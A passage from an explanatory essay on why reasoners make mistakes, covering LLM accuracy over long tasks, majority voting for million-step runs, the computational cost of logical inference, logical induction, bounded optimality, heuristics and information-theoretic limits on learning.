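Extended reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With it on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Telling models to recheck their totals was less effective, since some filled their context window and others made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting all but the last few turns from the history helped, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on the deleted turns.

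A final test measured how many words models could add up at once with at least 80% success. With extended reasoning, GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If slips were independent, these figures would mean about one slip in 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in 540 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3, which answered without intermediate steps, managed no more than six words. Every model had the same dictionary and instructions, so a difference in knowledge of the task can't explain why GPT-5 could add up hundreds of times more words than DeepSeek-V3.

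### Consistency in newer models

Models have improved a lot since then, but they still make mistakes on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to answer every related version correctly on every attempt.

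Much of this drop comes from compounding. Four independent answers, each with a 97% chance of being right, would all be right only 89% of the time. The five best models succeeded at least once on every family of questions, which suggests they had the necessary abilities but didn't use them reliably.

These models probably fail less often on easy questions in general than on this exam, because its designers built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than with text. A model that miscounts the mugs in a picture may have followed the right procedure with the wrong input.

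Another recent benchmark, *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026), compares what a model plans with what it then does, using 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories. The model designs experiments within a budget, and a separate AI agent works out the results from the laboratory's data. The model then reports its conclusions, and a third agent compares them with what the laboratory eventually found. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45 out of 100, while the route the human experts had taken scored about 98.

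Wan and Zhu had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, write a plan before each run, and checked which of the task's key decisions the plan contained. The model earned 87% of the available score on decisions it had stated in full, 66% on those where it had stated only the general principle, and 62% on those it had not mentioned. These figures don't measure the effect of planning very well, since a model is presumably more likely to write down the easier decisions.

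The decisions that went wrong even though the plan stated them in full are more informative. Of these 11 decisions, the model carried out 9 exactly as planned, then lost the score because it misread its results or made a mistake in its final report. It therefore rarely failed to do what it had planned. The model could choose an experiment in advance, but it could only work out what the readings meant after running it.

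When Opus 5.5 scored zero on a task, it had usually chosen its experiments poorly, most often by accepting an explanation without testing it. In one task, a sugar measurement on oysters came out about 30% too low. The model checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the sample. This is closer to the failures in the last section than to a slip, because the model did test the pipettes but stopped too soon.

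Researchers have also looked for unused knowledge inside a model. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a medical hazard. The model's answers identified 65 of the hazards, or 45%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, and it ranked a randomly chosen hazard above a randomly chosen harmless case 98% of the time. They describe the difference between the two figures as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour.

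That comparison is misleading because one figure measures ranking and the other measures detection. The data also make ranking easier than it should be. Doctors wrote half the cases, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, nearly all harmless. A classifier that could only tell the doctors' writing from the patients' would rank the pairs correctly about 83% of the time, counting ties as half.

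Still, 98% is well above 83%, so the model's internal activity probably contained information about hazards that didn't reach its answers. Even the best method of adjusting the activity to get that information into the answers recovered only 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, and it made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had found.

### Reliable results from unreliable steps

Engineers have long known how to get reliable results from parts that sometimes fail. In a 1956 paper, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed that machines built from such parts perform each operation several times and use the majority result. If three components are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong at once only about 0.03% of the time. The component that computes the majority can also fail, so von Neumann's design carried each signal on a bundle of wires and repeatedly brought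 the wires back toward the majority value.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a model for each move several times and accepted the first answer to get k votes ahead of every other.

To see how well this works, suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that there is only one wrong answer to choose from. Say the right answer wins by three, with five votes to two. Any particular order of those votes has probability p⁵(1 − p)². If every vote had gone the other way, the wrong answer would have won by three, and the probability of that is (1 − p)⁵p². The right answer's win is (p/(1 − p))³ times as likely as its mirror image. Every other way of winning by three gives the same ratio, so the odds that the right answer wins are (p/(1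 − p))³ to 1. For a lead of k votes:

Error per decision = 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

If the two answers start at even odds, each vote for one of them multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p), just as each head multiplied the odds on the biased coin by 1.2. At 99% accuracy, this factor is 99.

| Lead required (k) | Error per move | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|---|
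| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 98.9% |

Requiring a lead of three votes takes about 3.1 votes per move on average, and requiring a lead of four takes about 4.1. That third more votes raises the chance of a perfect run from 34% to 98.9%. A task 99 times as long would need a lead only one vote larger to have about the same chance of a perfect run, so very long procedures need not take many more votes per step than short ones.

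Meyerson and colleagues gave the strategy for the puzzle to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Its error rate was on the order of 1 in 1,000 for answers of normal length. At exactly that rate, the formula gives a 35% chance of a perfect run with a required lead of two votes and a 99.9% chance with a required lead of three. They required a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

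The voting worked partly because it took place at every move. If the model had produced whole lists of 1,000 moves with 99% accuracy on each move, only one list in 23,000 would have been correct, and a vote would hardly ever have included two correct lists. Each request also contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, so the model had no long record of earlier mistakes to continue.

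This may explain why Sinha and colleagues found voting much less useful. They took a majority vote at every turn of the running-total task with another model, Gemma3 12B, and the results improved only slightly. The votes all came from the same model reading the same long history, so whatever caused one wrong answer was likely to affect the others.

### Errors that voters share

The voting formula assumes that errors are independent, and average accuracy doesn't show whether they are. Two models could both be right 99% of the time, one with a 1% chance of error on every move, and the other always right on 99% of the moves and always wrong on the rest. Voting with a lead of four would make the first model almost perfect over a million moves. The second would still get about 10,486 moves wrong, regardless of the number of votes.

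Voting can even reduce accuracy. If a model is right only 30% of the time on a difficult step, requiring a four-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct answer to about 3%. A million-step run with just one such step would probably fail.

Before their long run, Meyerson and colleagues checked for shared errors by giving GPT-4.1 mini the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. It got no step wrong both times. This was reassuring but far from conclusive, because 10,000 steps could easily miss a problem that affects one step in 20,000, and that problem would occur about 50 times in a million-move run.

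Some errors in the full run were shared. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but the researchers found considerably more such steps when they counted every answer. They had expected this, and their system discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, on the theory that these are signs of faulty reasoning. This removed some of the shared errors. Even so, one step needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. Rewording the question between votes or using several different models might make errors more independent, but the experiment did neither.

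Voters who lack the same rule also make the same error, and asking them again won't teach them the rule. In the Harvard Medical School study on interpreting a positive test, the answer 95% was about two and a half times as common as the correct answer. If similar respondents voted until one of those two answers led by three votes, the wrong answer would win more than 90% of the time.

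## The cost of working out what knowledge implies

A reasoner that never made a mistake would still have to do its calculations, and some of them take far too long. Someone who knows the axioms of a branch of mathematics has, in a sense, all the information in its theorems, but still has to find the steps that lead from the axioms to each theorem.

In 1859, the mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians settled on the standard axioms of set theory in the early twentieth century and could derive nearly all known mathematics from them, but for another hundred years nobody could derive the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, 167 years after Riemann proposed it, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that the company's AI model, Claude, had helped to find (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic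 mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

### Why the standard theories leave out this cost

In both of the main formal theories of knowledge and belief, people are logically omniscient, meaning that they know everything their knowledge implies. This follows from the way the theories represent a state of mind, and is not a claim that the founders of either theory set out to make about people.

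The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka (1962), in *Knowledge and Belief*, gave logicians their standard model of knowledge. The model represents what a person knows by a set of possible worlds, which are all the ways things could be, as far as that person can tell. The person knows a statement if it is true in every one of these worlds. Someone who knows the axioms of set theory therefore knows every theorem that follows from them, because a theorem is true in every world where the axioms are. The model leaves out the work of proving the theorem, so the person knows it whether the proof has two lines or 17 million. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, avoid this result with a logic in which a person's beliefs grow beyond what they have learned only through some finite computation, which the logic does not specify.

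Probability theory has the same feature. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A, since B is true whenever A is. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, apply this to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, if the Riemann hypothesis follows from the axioms of mathematics, a perfect Bayesian who accepts those axioms must give it a probability of 100%, even though no one has proved it.

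This doesn't fit the way mathematicians treat evidence. The Riemann hypothesis is unproven, but computers have confirmed it in trillions of cases, and most mathematicians take this as some reason to believe it. Similarly, when Yitang Zhang proved a weaker form of the conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, Garrabrant and his colleagues were tempted to raise their confidence in the full conjecture. Standard probability theory can't determine how much to raise it, because it allows only 0% or 100% for such a conjecture from the start.

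Uncertainty about what one's knowledge implies differs from the kind that Bayes' rule handles. Someone may know exactly what program a computer is running and still not know what it will output. If the program's input depends on a coin toss they didn't see, thinking won't help and they have to look at the coin. If the program computes whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even, they need no more observations, but they still have to do the calculation.

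### How long it would take

People usually hold that beliefs shouldn't contradict each other. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out in 1986 how much work it takes to follow this rule. Suppose someone's beliefs are built from 140 simple statements, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The most direct way to check the beliefs for contradictions is to go through every combination of true and false, looking for one that makes all the beliefs true. There are 2¹⁴⁰ combinations, or about 1.4 × 10⁴².

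The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* mistakenly gives this figure as the number of pairs of beliefs to check, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. Checking every pair would still miss some contradictions. For example, "It is Monday or Tuesday", "It isn't Monday" and "It isn't Tuesday" can't all be true, though any two of them can.

By the same account, an extremely fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years, which implies checking more than 2 × 10²⁴ combinations a second. A computer that checked a billion billion a second would need about 44 million billion years. Faster machines help little because each additional statement doubles the work, so a computer a million times as fast could check only about 20 more statements in the same time.

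Going through every combination is a crude method, and a reasoner with complete knowledge of methods might know a much better one. Computer scientists count a method as fast if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. A problem belongs to the class P if a fast method can solve it, and to the class NP if a fast method can check a proposed solution. Consistency is in NP, because anyone given the right combination can quickly confirm that it makes all the beliefs true. It is also NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP.

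Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, many regard this conjecture, P ≠ NP, as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science. It remains unproved, so all results about NP-hard problems depend on it. If it is true, even a reasoner that knew every method would know none that solves every consistency problem quickly.

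### Inference in Bayesian networks

The same difficulty affects Bayes' rule once there are more than a few variables. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as diseases and symptoms, with arrows that typically run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. Listing the probability of every combination of 30 yes-or-no variables would take more than a billion entries, but the network needs at most 240 numbers if no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it.

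Those 240 numbers determine the answer to every question about the 30 variables, such as the probability of one disease given four symptoms. Even if the numbers are all correct, so that the reasoner has a correct prior in compact form, the reasoner still has to work out the answer, and adding up the relevant entries of the billion-line list is slow.

Gregory Cooper (1990), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks*, proved that calculating such probabilities exactly is NP-hard. The proof encodes a consistency problem in a network. For example, a separate fair coin toss could decide whether each of Cherniak's 140 statements is true, and a final variable would be true only if the tosses made all the beliefs true. The probability of that variable is above zero exactly when the beliefs are consistent, so a fast way to calculate it would also be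 a fast way to test consistency.

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby (1993) proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks is NP-hard* that accepting an approximate answer, which would be good enough for most purposes, does not avoid the problem. They showed that, for probabilities conditional on evidence, it is NP-hard to guarantee any fixed margin of error smaller than 50 percentage points, which is the margin anyone can guarantee by answering "50%" to every question.

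Simulation illustrates the difficulty. A reasoner can run the network many times with random numbers, keep the runs that match the evidence, and count how often the disease occurs in them. If the evidence has a probability of 1%, then 100,000 runs leave about 1,000, which usually give an answer within about three percentage points of the correct one. But if the evidence has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁴⁰, no run will match it in practice.

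These results concern the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every method is slow on some networks, but those may not be networks that anyone would want to use. Many ordinary cases are easy. If at most one path connects any two variables, exact calculation takes time roughly proportional to the size of the network. Programs that test logical consistency regularly handle engineering problems with hundreds of thousands of variables, because the structure of these problems lets the programs discard enormous numbers of combinations at once. So Cherniak's 20 billion years is not a good estimate of how long it would take to check a real person's beliefs. Knowing good methods helps enormously in such cases, but it doesn't guarantee a fast answer in all of them.

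Some problems can't be solved by any program, however long it runs. No program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it follows from the usual axioms, so no computer could be logically omniscient. Universal induction, an idealised way of learning from any data, can't be computed either.

### Weakening the demand for coherence

Philosophers who want to keep the rest of Bayesian reasoning have looked for a version that permits ignorance of logic. The usual argument that such ignorance is irrational is based on betting. Suppose someone gives a theorem a probability of 50%. On the usual reading of probabilities as betting prices, they will sell a ticket for about 50 cents that pays $1 if the theorem is true. They are then certain to lose about 50 cents, because the theorem is true in every logically possible world.

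Ian Hacking (1967), in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, questioned which worlds should count. The seller can't see that the loss is certain without first proving the theorem. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops this into a full theory. The worlds that count are those the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other means. A choice is irrational only if some alternative is better in all of those worlds. Learning a theorem then works like learning how a coin landed, since both rule out worlds.

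Pettigrew's example is a student who has just learned to use truth tables and has to assess the formula ((p → q) → p) → p. It is true whatever p and q are, but hardly anyone can see this at a glance, so the student checks the four rows of its table. Under the standard theory, the student is irrational to be unsure at the start, or to grow more confident with each row that comes out true. This seems harsh, and Hacking's theory doesn't imply it.

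People may also have logical knowledge that they fail to use, like Ryle's man who could recite road distances but not combine them. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, Elga and Rayo (2021) represent one mind by several sets of probabilities, each for a different kind of choice. In their model, different pieces of obvious logical information become available as the person's attention shifts.

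Hacking's approach shows that a reasoner can be unsure of a theorem without being irrational, but it gives very little guidance on how unsure to be. Before the student starts on the table, it permits a probability of 5% or 95% equally. Yet 10% is clearly a better probability than 95% for the claim that a particular remote digit of pi is a 7.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a much stronger condition. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as market prices. For each statement, traders can buy or sell a share that will be worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. The reasoner updates its prices every day while a slow process proves theorems one after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can exploit its prices by making unlimited profits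 while risking only a limited amount. "Efficient" again means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power, here of the number of days.

One consequence is that the price of every statement must eventually settle. If a price kept swinging forever between less than 40 cents and more than 60, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at the low price and sell it at the high one, making at least 20 cents each time. The trader's profits would have no limit, which can't happen with a logical inductor's prices. Similar arguments show that a logical inductor eventually gives a probability of about 10% to each possible value of a remote digit of pi, if no efficient method predicts such digits better. It also learns many patterns among theorems well before the slow process proves those theorems.

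Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer can do this. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single firm, with less weight on traders later in the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit.

The guarantees hold only in the long run, however, and no computer program can work out in general how long a logical inductor will take to price a provable statement close to $1. Suppose a program could compute, for any provable statement, a day after which its price would stay above 99 cents, and could do the same for any other threshold below $1. A statement whose price was below the threshold after that day could not be provable. Every unprovable statement would eventually fail this test for some threshold, because its price never settles at $1. By watching the prices and searching for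 a proof at the same time, the program could decide whether any statement was provable, which is impossible.

A sequence of prices that satisfies the logical induction criterion would still satisfy it if the first billion days of prices were replaced with nonsense. The criterion therefore doesn't limit how wrong a reasoner can be on any particular day. If a logical inductor had been running since 1859, its price for the Riemann hypothesis would eventually have approached $1 if the hypothesis is provable, but nobody could have known beforehand whether to trust the price in 1900 or in 2000. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical" and note that it doesn't choose what to think about.

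### Deciding how long to think

Savage's bet on a remote digit of pi, discussed earlier, involves this choice. Suppose that naming the digit correctly wins $10. A guess has a one in ten chance of being right, so it is worth $1 on average. Calculating the digit guarantees the $10, so it is worth $9 more than guessing. The bettor should calculate the digit if their time and effort are worth less than $9, and guess otherwise.

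Pettigrew uses this comparison to answer the objection that Hacking's theory is too lenient towards lazy people. It rests on a theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that a reasoner should never expect free information to make its decisions worse. Reasoning takes time and effort, but people can be criticized for declining to do it when the benefits would outweigh the time and effort. A reasoner that could draw conclusions without any time or effort would be irrational not to draw every one that might affect its decisions. It might still be rational to leave many observations unmade, since making them would still take time and effort.

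But the comparison also takes thought. A chess player with five minutes left could first consider how long to spend choosing a move, then how long to spend considering that, and so on. If every piece of thinking needed a prior calculation to justify it, the player would run out of time before considering any moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Savage suspected that no theory could account for the time and effort that thinking takes without paradox, though he admitted that he couldn't prove it.

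This regress has the same form as Ryle's regress of principles, and it ends in a similar way. At some point the reasoner has to stop or go on thinking without having calculated that it should. Doyle (1992), in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning*, explains how this can still be rational. An explicitly rational choice is one an agent reaches by comparing the alternatives, while an implicitly rational choice is simply the best available, however the agent reaches it. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion with similar tastes may choose well with hardly any thought. Logic is little help in deciding when to stop because, as Doyle observes, all sound inferences are equally good by its standards. A reasoner guided by logic alone could therefore go on drawing sound but useless conclusions indefinitely.

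*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) sets a precise standard for agents with limited computing power. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the program that does best on average in a given environment, out of all the programs its machine can run. Russell and Subramanian reject the stricter standard that an agent should always take the best action, because no real machine can work it out in time. A chess program that eventually finds the best move might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They also reject requiring an agent to choose the best possible deliberation before each decision, since making that choice is often harder than the decision itself.

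In one of their examples, an agent can use any of three procedures to choose an action, and a deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds. The agent scores nothing if it hasn't finished a procedure by the deadline. The table also shows what happens if the machine becomes twice as fast.

| Time needed | Quality of the answer | Expected score | Expected score at double speed |
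|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 7 seconds | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The thorough, 7-second procedure gives the best answers, but it meets the deadline only 30% of the time. On the original machine, the agent does better with the 5-second procedure, and running several procedures in a row doesn't improve on 0.25. On the faster machine, the thorough procedure is best. Each procedure's answers are equally good on both machines, so one can't tell which procedure a rational agent would use without knowing its hardware and deadlines.

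The agent no longer faces the regress, because it just runs its program, but a designer has to find that program. Russell and Subramanian calculate that a computer with eight megabytes of memory could hold any of 2^(2²⁶) chess programs, a number with about 20 million digits, and they had not identified the best one. At least one search can serve all the decisions that the program will ever make. Even so, they expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for anything but simple agents. They therefore also define a weaker standard, which a program meets if it would do as well as any rival on hard problems when given a machine faster by some fixed factor.

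### When a simple rule beats the full method

So far, less thinking has meant a worse answer at a lower price. Sometimes, though, a simple rule gives better answers than a more sophisticated method. The reason is that an estimate can be wrong in two ways. Bias is the error that remains on average, however often one repeats the procedure, and variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. For squared errors,

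Expected squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two people who don't know this try to estimate the rate. The first flips it ten times and reports the proportion of heads. This estimate has no bias, so its expected squared error equals its variance, which is 0.6 × 0.4 / 10, or 0.024. The second ignores the coin and always says 50%. That estimate has no variance but is off by 0.1, so its expected squared error is 0.01. The person who ignores the evidence has the lower expected error until the first has made 24 flips.

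The ten flips could equally be ten runs of a simulation. A reasoner who has all the data but time for only ten runs faces the same variance, so a shortage of computation can favour a simple rule just as a shortage of data can.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on bounded rationality describes several cases in which simple methods predict well. The usual way to predict one quantity from several others is linear regression, which calculates how much weight to give each one. With few data, these weights are unreliable, and counting the factors for and against often predicts new cases better. The psychologist Robyn Dawes used an even simpler method to predict whether couples would rate themselves as happily married. He subtracted how often they argued from how often they had sex. The result was negative for only two of the 30 happy couples and for all 12 unhappy couples.

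These successes are only limited evidence against the ideal method. Guessing 50% works because the coin is nearly fair. If it landed heads 90% of the time, that guess would be far less accurate than an estimate from ten flips. A reasoner with a correct prior would already know how often coins are nearly fair and would combine that with the flips, so no simple rule could beat it on average. Simple rules win when the competing method starts without such knowledge or can't use it in time. They also have to suit the problem. Comparisons across many data sets have found that for almost every data set, some simple model does well, but no single simple model does well on all of them.

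### Karlan's defence of heuristics

In *Reasoning with heuristics*, Karlan (2021) argues that people who use such rules, or heuristics, are often being as rational as they can be. Ordinary people can't carry out an ideal method perfectly, and a heuristic is often more accurate than their poor attempt at one. An adviser who knew all their limitations and wanted them to have accurate beliefs would tell them to use the heuristic. Karlan calls this a local maximum of rationality, like the top of a hill with higher mountains elsewhere.

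One of Karlan's examples is a heuristic called Take the Best. Someone using it to choose between two policies looks for the most important consideration that separates them and decides on that alone. In one set of tests, Take the Best predicted facts about cities more accurately than six other methods. Karlan is more cautious about the recognition heuristic, by which a person who has heard of Munich but not of Dortmund concludes that Munich is larger. This heuristic is sensible when one has to guess, but it is a poor reason to stop looking for information. Proponents claimed that it could also pick shares better than professional investors, but two later studies failed to confirm this.

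Other writers draw more radical conclusions from the same evidence. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues hold that rationality is a tool for reaching one's goals in the real world and needn't conform to the rules of logic and probability. Falk Lieder and his colleagues argue that a definition of rationality for real agents has to account for the computation that reasoning requires. The philosopher Adam Morton goes furthest and denies that any coherent concept of rationality exists. He argues that heuristics work only in particular circumstances, that no general principle explains why, and that people would need abilities they lack to know which patterns of thought are best given their limits.

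Karlan replies that we need the traditional standard to say what is wrong with a heuristic when it fails. Valid deductions lead from truths to truths in every environment, whereas heuristics do well only in familiar ones. Many people who read a description of a politically active woman named Linda judge it more likely that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, though this cannot be true. Karlan can say that this answer is wrong even though the habit behind it is usually a good one.

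That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Morton, because a person still has to recognise when the circumstances are unfamiliar. Karlan's evidence for accuracy is also weaker in places than it looks. Karlan supports one model, which simplifies a problem to a few relevant factors, by citing its success in predicting how people reason. But a model can predict how people reason even if they reason badly.

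### Errors that were worth avoiding

A mistake, as defined at the start, is a worse conclusion than one's information supports. This definition is ambiguous when thinking takes time and effort. If information supports everything it implies, then a mathematician in 1900 who was 90% sure of the Riemann hypothesis was making a mistake, and anyone without logical omniscience makes mistakes constantly. If it supports only what the reasoner could have worked out with reasonable effort, the mathematician made no mistake.

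On the second reading, Pettigrew's comparison of costs and gains separates the cases fairly well. The students who said that the ball cost 10 pence could have checked their answer in a few seconds, so their error was worth avoiding. In Russell and Subramanian's example, if the deadline comes after nine seconds, an agent that ran the 5-second procedure has a worse answer than it could have had. But it could not have known the deadline when it started, and it had chosen the best program for its machine. Its error is like that of the forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on a day that stays dry.

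For someone who does not yet have a proof, the work required is the whole search, including all the attempts that would fail. After someone has spent ten years finding the proof, it may take a minute to read, and a reader may well think that anyone should have seen it.

For the same reason, an error can be excusable in one person but not in another. Pettigrew has taught logic and worked through the proofs of de Morgan's laws, two elementary rules about "and", "or" and "not", a hundred times, and would be irrational to doubt them, but a first-year student who has just met them would not. Prior knowledge of results, and not only of methods, makes further conclusions easier to reach, so the errors that remain are less excusable in a reasoner that starts with more of it.

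## How much data an ideal learner still needs

The ideal learner has a correct prior and needs no time to think, so none of the errors described so far can affect it. It lacks only the answer it is trying to learn. Haussler and Barron's omniscient scientist already knows that answer, so any difference in performance between the two must come from the need to learn.

More thought can't close this gap. In *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) prove the data processing inequality, a standard theorem that no calculation on the data can increase the information the data carry about the truth. Someone who has flipped the coin once has about 0.007 bits of information about which coin it is, and can't get more by thinking longer about that flip.

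### Two coins

Suppose again that a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased, and that the biased coin lands heads 60% of the time. The learner must decide which it is after a fixed number of flips and be wrong at most one time in twenty. Its best rule is to choose the option with the higher posterior probability, which is "biased" if more than about 55% of the flips are heads.

In n flips, the two coins give 0.5n and 0.6n heads on average, so the cut-off lies 0.05n from each average. The number of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.5√n, which puts the cut-off about 0.1√n standard deviations from each average. A 5% error rate requires 0.1√n = 1.645, so n ≈ 270.

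| Flips | Chance of naming the wrong coin |
|---|---|
| 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 16% |
| 270 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% |

Knowing more statistics cannot improve on these figures, because they already assume the best possible use of the flips. But a learner that stops as soon as the odds reach 19 to 1 either way needs only about half as many flips on average, though it will occasionally need many more than 270.

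The number of flips needed depends heavily on how different the coins are. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 90% of the time takes about a dozen flips, but telling it from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 27,000. When the difference is small, halving it quadruples the number of flips.

### One rule out of 1,024

Suppose next that one of 1,024 equally likely rules determines the yes-or-no answer, or label, to every question of some kind. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, the learner needs ten bits of information to identify the rule. A label can supply at most one bit on average, so the learner needs at least ten labels. Ten are enough if each question splits the remaining rules evenly between yes and no. Each label then halves the number of remaining rules, from 1,024 to 512, then to 256, until only one is left after ten labels.

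Many sets of rules require far more labels. If the answer is "yes" to only one question under each of the 1,024 rules, and that question is different for each rule, a "no" rules out just one candidate. The first label then supplies about 0.011 bits on average. If the questions come in a fixed order, the learner will see about 500 before it reaches the "yes". But it could predict "no" every time and be wrong only once, so it can predict well long before it knows the rule.

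*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) gives a similar contrast for inputs of d binary digits. About d² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to bring the average loss below 1/d. But to have even a 50% chance of identifying the rule exactly, any learner needs on the order of 2ᵈ examples, which is nearly every possible input. This is because two rules can differ on a single input, and a learner can't tell them apart until it sees that input. With 20 digits, that means hundreds of examples for a low average loss and roughly a million for the exact rule.

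Now suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong, at random. If the remaining rules split evenly on a question, there is still one bit of uncertainty about its label, but 0.47 bits of that are noise and would remain even for someone who knew the rule. Each label therefore gives at most 0.53 bits of information about the rule, so the learner needs at least 19 labels to get ten bits.

An obvious method is to ask each of ten well-chosen questions seven times, using 70 labels in total, and take the majority answer to each. If the errors are independent, this identifies the rule about 97% of the time. A reasoner who knew more about designing questions could use fewer labels, but it could not get the full ten bits from 18.

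### Fano's inequality

A learner that accepts a small risk of error doesn't need all ten bits. In 1952, the information theorist Robert Fano worked out how much it can do without. Suppose the learner has to guess which of M equally likely hypotheses is true, and after seeing the data it is wrong with probability e. To remove its remaining uncertainty, someone could first tell it whether the guess is right. That takes at most h(e) bits, where h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability e. If the guess is wrong, the helper would also have to say which of the other M − 1 hypotheses is true, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The learner started out lacking log₂ M bits, so the data must have supplied the rest:

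Information from the data ≥ log₂ M − h(e) − e × log₂(M − 1)

For 1,024 rules and a 5% error rate, this is 10 − 0.29 − 0.50, or about 9.2 bits. The learner therefore needs at least 18 noisy labels, only one fewer than if it accepted no risk of error.

For the two coins, the last term is zero and the learner needs at least 0.71 bits. Each flip supplies at most about 0.0073 bits, so the minimum is 98 flips. This is well below the 270 that a learner with a fixed number of flips needs, mainly because later flips partly repeat the information from earlier ones. Fano's inequality can therefore prove that a number of observations is too small, but not that it is large enough. The bound applies to every possible method of reasoning.

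### Mistakes along the way

So far the learner has only had to identify the true rule at the end. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994), in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning Using Information Theory*, ask how many wrong predictions it makes before then. Their model has noiseless labels. Before seeing each label, the learner adds up the probabilities of the remaining rules that give the answer yes, does the same for those that give no, and predicts the answer with the higher total.

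If the less likely answer has probability p, the learner makes a mistake with probability p, and the label provides h(p) bits of information on average. The table also includes a simpler learner that picks one of the remaining rules at random, in proportion to its probability, and uses that rule's prediction.

| Probability of the less likely answer | Expected information | Best learner's chance of a mistake | Random-rule learner's chance of a mistake |
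|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 1% | 2% |

The more likely an ideal learner is to mispredict a label, the more information it gains from seeing that label. If it is certain to predict the label correctly, it learns nothing. Haussler and colleagues use this relationship to bound the lowest achievable chance of a mistake. If a label supplies 0.47 bits on average, that chance is between 10% and about 23%. It is 10% if the two possible labels always have probabilities of 90% and 10%, and about 23% if the learner faces an even split 47% of the time and is certain the rest of the time. The upper bound is always half the expected information in bits, and the lower bound is a special case of Fano's inequality.

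Information adds up from one label to the next, so the same bounds apply to totals. A learner facing 1,024 equally likely rules can expect at most five mistakes, however many labels it sees. If 1,000 labels are just enough to reveal the whole rule, it can expect at least 0.9 mistakes, even though it reasons perfectly.

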